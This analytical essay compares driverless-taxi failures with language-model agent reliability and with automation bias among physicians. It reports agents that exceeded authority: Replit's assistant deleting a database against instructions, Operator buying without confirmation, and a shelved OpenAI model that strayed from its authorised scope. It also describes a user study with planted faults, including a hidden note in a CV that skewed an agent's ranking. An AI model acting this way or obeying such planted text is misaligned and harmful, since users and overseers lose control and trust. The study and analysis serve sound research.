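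Both analyses rely on crash reports that companies file and on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, so they are not fully independent. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate the same rates for them. Still, only an implausibly large reporting error could turn an 80 per cent advantage into a disadvantage.

The comparison covers only some kinds of driving. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. Analysts mentioned in Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only city roads the company has mapped in advance. The record is therefore strong evidence about ordinary situations and about whatever exceptional ones the cars met on those streets.

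### Fixing one surprise at a time

Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that a company may not be able to eliminate failures by fixing each new one as it appears. His argument depends on how many different kinds of surprise there are.

In two hypothetical cities, a taxi meets one dangerous surprise in every 10,000 trips. The first city has ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100,000 trips. A fleet making 500,000 trips a week there meets each kind about five times a week, so its engineers can learn about all of them within a month.

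In the second city there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in a billion trips. The fleet makes 26 million trips a year and meets about 2,600 surprises, almost all of them different. Even if the engineers fix every one perfectly, they remove less than 3 per cent of the danger, so the fleet will meet almost as many surprises the next year. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very rare kinds of event make up a large share of the total.

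Koopman concluded that a car must cope with novelty and detect when it has encountered something unexpected. This is close to McCarthy's complaint about MYCIN, which could not detect that cholera was outside its knowledge.

One fix can cover many unexpected situations. A car that always waits for a person's approval after hitting something unidentified doesn't need a separate rule for each way a pedestrian might end up underneath it. Quick braking also helps with dangers that nobody has listed. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports the company's claims that the car had slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 before it hit the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Federal investigators are still examining the case.

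How heavy the tail is on real roads is an empirical question, and Waymo's recalls offer some evidence. (A recall of this kind usually means a software update, and the cars may stay on the road.)

- In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed stopped school buses.
- In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 because they might not stop for a flooded road. An empty taxi had driven into floodwater in San Antonio.
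- In June it recalled 3,871 after at least 13 incidents in which cars entered closed sections of freeway.
- In November it issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One was for driving in closed freeway lanes and the other for mishandling police officers' hand signals.

Human drivers understand all of these situations. A learner can read about school buses in the driver's handbook, yet Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the school-bus failure an "edge case", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The term is convenient for a company because it makes a weakness in the software sound like an unusual event on the road.

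The freeway failures fit Koopman's argument quite well. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026 after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks, then updated the software and resumed in July. Between 1 October and 9 November, cars entered closed lanes another 11 times. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked eight of these closures, and that three of the incidents happened after Waymo had tightened its restrictions. Signs, cones and vehicles are arranged in many different ways at roadworks, and a fix for one arrangement may not work for another.

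The school-bus failures probably continued because Waymo's fix was inadequate. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* says Austin's school district reported at least five violations after Waymo said it had fixed the software. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November 2026 federal regulators began to examine whether the remedy had failed, since most of the violations they knew of had come after it. If the cause were a heavy tail of rare situations, one would expect new failures to differ from the old ones.

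The hand-signal recall followed a collision in May. A police officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without a signal from the officer and hit another vehicle. The Cruise software had also lost track of a person who was still there. It is somewhat encouraging for Koopman's critics that two such different events share a weakness that engineers could work on directly.

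### A driver, a remote helper or a safe stop

If a company cannot prepare its software for every surprise, it can arrange for something else to take over, and the oldest such arrangement is a human supervisor. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is weaker than it sounds. Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand and leave the operator with the parts they could not work out how to automate. Because the machine does the everyday work, the operator gets little practice and her skills fade. When the machine fails, she has to work out what is happening and take control at one of the hardest moments in the job.

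Better automation makes this problem worse. Suppose a supervising driver has to take over once a day. After a year he has done it a few hundred times, mostly in easy cases. If engineers improve the software until it needs him only once in two years, he gets almost no practice, and the cases left to him are the ones the engineers could not solve. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automatic systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training their operators.

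People also monitor a reliable aid less closely, as the cockpit experiments found. IIHS says that supervising the partly automated cars sold to the public is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its supervising driver was looking at her phone.

Koopman nevertheless argues that Cruise removed its supervising drivers too early, and that a supervising driver could have prevented the dragging. He is probably right about that case, because it takes little skill to feel the car run over something and keep the car from moving again. Unlike the other fallbacks, a supervising driver can also act when the software has detected nothing wrong. But she has to be paid for every hour of driving, which removes most of the commercial reason for making a taxi driverless.

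Remote helpers are cheaper because a few can serve many cars. They also avoid part of Bainbridge's problem because they can get regular practice with rare situations. Situations that a single driver would meet once in 14 years come up 50 times a week across the fleet.

Remote helpers can't act quickly enough in some emergencies. Cruise's staff connected to the car within five seconds of the collision, but the car had begun dragging the woman after less than two. Helpers are useful for decisions that can wait, such as how to get around a parked lorry. The power cut showed a second limit. A company hires enough helpers for a normal day, but a disaster makes many cars need help at once and also damages the network that connects the cars to the helpers.

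A driverless taxi can stop without a person's help or a telephone signal, but whether stopping is safe depends on what surrounds the car. Unlike a stationary lift, which gets in nobody's way, a stationary taxi may block a fire engine, and on a freeway other vehicles may run into it. The Cruise car did its worst damage while trying to reach a better place to stop.

Koopman recommends that after a collision the car combine two of these by staying where it is briefly, until a remote helper has looked. This would hold up traffic for some seconds after each collision, which seems a very minor drawback. It would not have helped in the power cut, where staying put and waiting for a helper caused the jams.

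Something also has to trigger a taxi to stop or call for help. According to Tiền Phong, the taxis that entered closed freeway lanes could carry on at high speed because the software had not recognised the closure. One of them was carrying passengers in an earlier incident in May. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Elliot Slade told CBS News his taxi sped up as it passed through a construction zone with police in the distance, and that he told his fiancée they were going to die. Slade recognised at once that something was wrong, but he had no steering wheel to use.

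### Is a good average enough?

The Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road-safety offices, complaining that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Anyone who wants to keep the cars off city streets until they can handle every closed lane has to justify the injuries and deaths that would occur because of the delay.

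The average also includes crashes in which a Waymo injures someone through an error no human would have made, and these count like any other crash in the table. Human drivers also fail in ways that software does not, such as by drinking, falling asleep or sending messages. The driver of the Nissan hit a woman he could have seen in front of him, and fled.

However, crash rates omit some of the harm. For example, they don't count a patient harmed because a stalled taxi delayed an ambulance. An average crash rate over city streets is also weak evidence of how safe the cars would be in an earthquake or on a freeway at night, situations they have rarely or never encountered.

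It also matters whether other people can predict a failure. Road workers behind a row of cones know that drivers sometimes speed or get distracted, and they arrange the site accordingly. They have less defence against a car that drives into the closed lane as if it were open. They also bear this risk without getting a ride, much as subpostmasters had to pay for the errors of a system somebody else chose.

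Waymo says the 11 closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but 11 incidents are too few to show that the risk of injury is low. The formula that Kalra and Paddock used gives a 5 per cent chance of no injuries in 11 incidents even if each one had a 24 per cent chance of injuring someone.

The argument from average safety therefore seems strong for the streets where Waymo built its record, but weak elsewhere. California's DMV made much the same distinction on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" but let them keep using ordinary streets. It cited three taxis that had entered roadworks near Burlingame on 5 November and one that tried the next day to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states.

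This is better evidence than the Cruise case for the factual reading of the robustness claim. Nobody had been hurt, and the DMV gave the repeated failures as its reason, not concealment. Mawakana said in 2025 that society would accept a death caused by a driverless taxi as long as companies were transparent about safety. She may be right, but the DMV has now refused to accept some non-fatal failures from a company it did not accuse of hiding them.

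Passengers have been much less demanding. In September 2026, after the power cut and three of the recalls, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, its highest monthly total there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). This doesn't necessarily mean that passengers trust the taxis too much. On the evidence so far, a passenger is right to think that the taxi is less likely than a human driver to injure her, at least on city streets.

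In early 2025, however, the motoring organisation AAA found that 13 per cent of American drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. This is consistent with the ridership figures, because a taxi company can fill its cars with a small minority of the public. AAA's question does not show whether people feared ordinary crashes or strange ones. The Teamsters (2026), a union that represents drivers and opposes driverless trucks, cites a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human safety operator aboard every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. Bainbridge's argument suggests that such an operator would do more to reassure voters than to protect them.

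The DMV says the freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. It has not publicly set a numerical standard for this, and the choice of number would matter a great deal. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, Waymo would need them to pass about 3,000 closures without entering any.

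## Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

An agent built on a language model will attempt almost any task that someone can describe in words, whereas a driverless taxi does one job. The model reads the request, chooses a tool such as a web browser or file editor, and uses the result to choose its next step. It repeats this until it stops and reports back. By 2025 people were using such agents to search the web, write software and manage their email.

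This breadth makes it hard to say which situations are ordinary for an agent. MYCIN's developers could list the infections they had prepared it for, but nobody can list everything people will ask a general-purpose agent to do. Even on a familiar task, an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

### Succeeding often and succeeding every time

Developers usually test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and report the share that an agent completes in a single attempt. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent,

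pass^k = *p*ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent, chance of succeeding on all eight attempts, a measure called pass^8. To raise its pass^8 to 90 per cent, it would have to succeed 98.7 per cent of the time.

In τ-bench, the agent deals with a customer, played by another language model, and must follow a company's written policies. A program then compares the company's database with the state it should be in. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25 per cent on the retail tasks.

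A benchmark's average success rate can hide whether an agent fails unpredictably or always on the same tasks. Suppose one agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other ten. Both average 90 per cent, but pass^8 is 43 per cent for the first and 90 per cent for the second. The second is much easier to work with, because its user can learn which ten tasks to do herself. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency by dividing pass^k by the single-attempt success rate, which at k = 8 gives 0.48 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

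Inconsistency does less harm when somebody can recognise a good result. In eight attempts, an agent that succeeds half the time has a 0.4 per cent chance of succeeding every time, but a 99.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A programmer with good automatic tests can run the agent eight times and keep a version that works, but this doesn't help a customer whose refund has already gone to the wrong account.

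METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has found a similar gap. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model's chance of completing it falls to a given level. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the estimate at a 50 per cent chance of success was nearly five hours, according to The Decoder. At 80 per cent, it was 27 minutes.

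METR fits a curve in which each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by a constant factor. These two estimates imply that each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. If the curve kept that shape, the model would have a 95 per cent chance of success only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less. This figure is an extrapolation, and a few faulty tasks in METR's set could change it a lot.

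Newer models can do much longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. But a 50 per cent time horizon, however long, is the task length at which the model fails half the time.

### Ordinary requests in different words

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces twelve measures of reliability based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It tests 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

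| Property | Part of the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five attempts at every task | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Tool failures, renamed data fields and reworded requests | Most models coped well with failures and renaming, but many did not with rewording |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence in its own work | Confidence matches average success better than it did, but often fails to identify the failures |
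| Safety | Broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount | Fewer violations in recent models |

Over 24 months, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task.

The formula for consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that fails all five attempts also scores 1 because it is equally consistent, so Rabanser and colleagues report reliability alongside accuracy rather than in place of it.

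They also use "robustness" in a narrower sense than in the robustness claim. Their score is an agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that completes 40 per cent of its tasks both with and without tool failures gets a perfect score, though few people would consider that acceptable.

The result for reworded requests is a problem for both sides of the robustness dispute, because both tend to assume that ordinary performance is dependable. One side says that an agent must handle exceptional situations, and the other says that a good ordinary record is enough. Most agents handled a tool that stopped responding, which is a mildly exceptional situation. Yet many models were affected by changes in wording, such as a customer typing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", which is an ordinary situation.

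An agent that could identify the tasks it was likely to fail could ask for help with them, but confidence that is accurate on average isn't enough for this. If an agent succeeds on 80 tasks in 100 and reports 80 per cent confidence every time, its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't show the user which 20 results to check. On GAIA, agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures had not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse.

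These results come from only two benchmarks, and faulty tasks can make an agent look unreliable. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Most agents' confidence looked more justified on those 26, because faulty answer keys no longer marked correct work wrong. Rabanser and colleagues also had to choose how to weight their measures, so the broad pattern is more informative than any single score.

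### Use despite known errors

Many people and companies have adopted these systems anyway. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's users at more than 800 million, which matches the weekly figure OpenAI announced in October 2025. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

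Many users know that these systems make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Newspapers have also reported that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a working database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation.

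Programming is the largest use of agents. Anthropic attributed nearly half of the agent activity on its public programming interface to software engineering, and judged most agents' actions to be low-risk and reversible. Maes had recommended delegating tasks where errors do little harm, and people seem to have done roughly that. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. The company also says that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week with it.

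If these agents are fragile, their popularity refutes the factual reading of the robustness claim in its general form. A defender could reply that people have accepted the combination of an agent and a programmer who reviews its work, and that this combination is robust. Rabanser and colleagues similarly say that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The defender's reply depends on whether the programmer actually reviews the work.

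### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said this was because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. MYCIN and the Waymo cars failed because they lacked some ability they needed, but an agent can be fully able to do a job and still do something that nobody authorised.

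The decision is fairly good evidence that a developer will sometimes refuse an unreliable agent, since OpenAI presumably gave up revenue by delaying it. It doesn't show that customers would have refused the agent too, because they were unlikely to have the information OpenAI had. To use invented numbers, suppose an agent exceeds its authority once in 1,000 jobs. A user who gives it 100 jobs has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing this, while a developer who runs 100,000 tests will see it about 100 times.

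Waymo's passengers similarly judged the taxis mostly by their own rides, while California's DMV judged them by incidents across the whole fleet. So if exceptional failures are rare and serious, the claim that agents must cope with more than ordinary situations is more likely to hold for regulators and developers than for users.

### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code normally asks for permission before it takes an action such as changing a file, but a user can turn on automatic approval. New users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times.

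*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* describes this as a change in supervision, in which people stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may have a simpler explanation. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so she rarely has to interrupt it.

The figures can't show whether the experienced users trusted the agent too much, because they don't include how many of its mistakes those users caught. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual, since anyone whose work the agent ruined in the first week has probably stopped using it. Those who stayed may have had good reason to trust it with the kind of work they gave it.

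Anthropic suggests that users trust the agent too little. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was steady, with no jumps when new models appeared, which Anthropic takes as a sign that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang" and compares it with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

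That comparison is weak. METR's hours are the time a skilled person would need, while the 45 minutes is how long the agent ran, and an agent may work much faster than a person. The model also fails five-hour tasks half the time, and few people would leave an agent alone with a job at that failure rate unless a failure would do almost no harm. METR's estimate for 80 per cent success was 27 minutes, which makes the users' caution look much more reasonable. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it benefits if people use it more.

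### Agents that somebody had tampered with

Li and colleagues tested directly whether people notice when an agent misleads them. They recruited 303 people online and gave each three tasks from a set of nine. The experimenters had planted hidden faults in all the agents. In one task, a concealed note in a job applicant's CV changed how the agent ranked the candidates. In another, an agent comparing travel options inflated one company's price to favour a rival.

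Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual, and Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The rate was 8.6 per cent with a single warning at the start, 20 per cent with a small warning with every reply, and 25 per cent when an alert interrupted the user at a suspicious moment. Only 2.7 per cent correctly identified what had gone wrong.

The paper presents the 8.6 per cent as a share of participants, but it fits a share of tasks better, since 47 of the 549 tasks in a group of 183 people would give that figure. A separate table lists 85 of the 303 people, or 28 per cent, as having perceived an attack. The paper also gives two sets of group sizes, with about 100 people in each group in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the comparison between warnings is uncertain.

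Because every agent was faulty, we cannot tell how many people would have reported something odd about a sound one. The interrupting alert is also a flawed test because it told users that something looked suspicious. Most of them still reported nothing unusual.

The alert helped most when checking was easy. The share of users who noticed the problem rose from 6.3 to 40 per cent for an agent that wrote cover letters, and from 9.8 to 50 per cent for one that searched the web. For the travel agent it rose only from 7.9 to 15 per cent, probably because users had to leave the task to check the price. A user who won't do that for every ticket may be behaving sensibly, at least when the overcharge is small.

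It is less clear that excessive trust caused the failures. Before the tasks, 97 per cent of participants reported moderate or high trust that AI agents would do tasks correctly. But people with high initial trust noticed problems in 8.3 per cent of cases, about as often as the rest (8.2 per cent). The gap was larger for trust during the task, with 23 per cent noticing when trust was low and 7 per cent when it was not. However, people may have trusted an agent less because they had already noticed something wrong.

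Some participants said they had been concentrating on the job. Similarly, people who were watching the Georgia Tech robot overlooked the exit sign. Many people who saw repeated warnings or alerts but still missed the fault said they trusted the agents more afterwards, apparently because a system that gives warnings seems well designed.

Li and colleagues' experiment better supports the conclusion that expertise did not protect people than the stronger claim they argue for, that technical experts are more easily misled than other people. With the single warning, experts noticed problems in 6.8 per cent of cases and others in 9.6 per cent, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

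### Doctors who followed wrong advice

Medicine allows a stricter test, because experts can score a diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the original recommendations. For the other half, the experimenters put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases, choosing errors that a trained doctor should be able to spot.

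*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average diagnostic reasoning score of 84.9 per cent with the original advice and 73.3 per cent with the altered advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of physicians in both groups consulted the advice, so the averages include some who never looked at it.

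The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they would have done better alone. The error rate of one in two was also much higher than the physicians had reason to expect, and they got no feedback that would have revealed it.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to help physicians decide when to check a language model's recommendations. Seventy-two physicians with AI training received six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations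 alone.

This is encouraging, and a doctor can take in a traffic light in a second. But the experimenters added the errors themselves, and another model may easily spot errors of that kind. The other models could share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light might then be green when the doctor needs a warning.

Experience reduces over-trust somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers rated 79.7 and 19.8 per cent correctly. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both lay people and physicians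 deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own opinion.

### Doctors who resisted it, or ignored it

Other medical studies found much less deference. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings of tissue samples with help from an image-analysis model. The model was wrong in 120 of these readings. In 12 of those, or 10 per cent, the pathologists adopted the wrong prediction and did worse because of it. That is far below the 65 per cent of false recommendations that Skitka's students followed.

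*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, while correct advice fixed a mistaken judgement in 29. The experts rarely changed their minds, but on this measure their changes did slightly more harm than good.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians in working clinics had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A program used to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot from notes by those who didn't did little better than chance. This counts against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that physicians trusted the chatbot the right amount, because those who ignored it completely would also have written ordinary notes.

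Physicians have also failed to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 American physicians access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Working alone on the same cases, the model scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it.

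Physicians with access to the model therefore gained little of the benefit it could have given them. One explanation is that they trusted the model too little, like Dzindolet's students, who preferred their own answers to those of a better aid. The physicians may also have asked it poor questions, and the written cases may have favoured the model, as in MYCIN's test.

Physicians in *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) were sceptical of models that didn't show how they had obtained their evidence, and some of their doubt was probably justified. In one case, a model recommended a large infusion of fluid for a patient with a kidney injury after heart failure, which could overload a weak heart. The model seems to have applied a rule that would suit a patient with cholera. A doctor who rejects this advice shows good judgement, but a measure based on how often doctors accept AI advice would wrongly count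 the rejection as under-use.

More recent results for doctors working with a model are better. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians in a randomised trial that year diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion, but they still did not reliably outperform the AI alone. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from stronger models and how much from doctors having learned to use them.

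### What a better model would change

Measurements of agents go out of date quickly. GPT-4o's failures on τ-bench are weak evidence about a model from late 2026, and companies have released stronger models since Rabanser and colleagues ran their tests. The gap between GPT-4 and the physicians in 2024 also depended on that model. But the arithmetic of repeated attempts doesn't change, so a new model still needs a success rate near 99 per cent on each attempt to have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

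Experiments with planted errors mainly test people. The physicians in the follow-up trial used a newer ChatGPT, but the experimenters had written the mistakes themselves, so the newer model could not protect them. Li and colleagues' hidden instructions worked on GPT-4o in nearly 99 per cent of trials. A newer model might resist more of them, so users would meet a misleading agent less often, but they would not necessarily be any better at noticing one.

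People base their daily reliance on the record they see, so over-reliance could grow even while results improve. In an invented example, an older agent makes 20 errors in 100 jobs and its user catches 80 per cent of them, leaving four. A newer agent makes only three errors in 100 jobs, but the user has grown less watchful and catches 20 per cent, leaving an average of 2.4. The user is still better off with the newer agent, unless each remaining error does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as before.

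Other people's behaviour may add to this. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who could do a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. When they could see their peers accepting answers unchecked, a score for over-reliance rose from about 0.3 to 0.51. Making checks visible reversed the effect. The simulation assumes, rather than tests, that seeing others skip the check makes skipping it more attractive. If people do behave this way, a large number of users could make a system look safer than any of them has reason to believe.

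Language models may also invite more trust than earlier programs because of how they write. Unlike an accounting package that produces a false total, a language model can write a persuasive argument for its mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that fluent, confident text makes errors harder to detect, and that a model's versatility can make it seem competent at everything. They cite lawyers who unknowingly gave a court six cases that a language model had invented.

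The suspicion that fluent language makes people more likely to follow wrong advice is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested this. The radiologists followed wrong advice when it was only a category on a screen, and the pilots when it was a single warning message. A trial could measure the effect of fluent language by giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis, either as a bare label or with a fluent explanation, and counting how many accept each.
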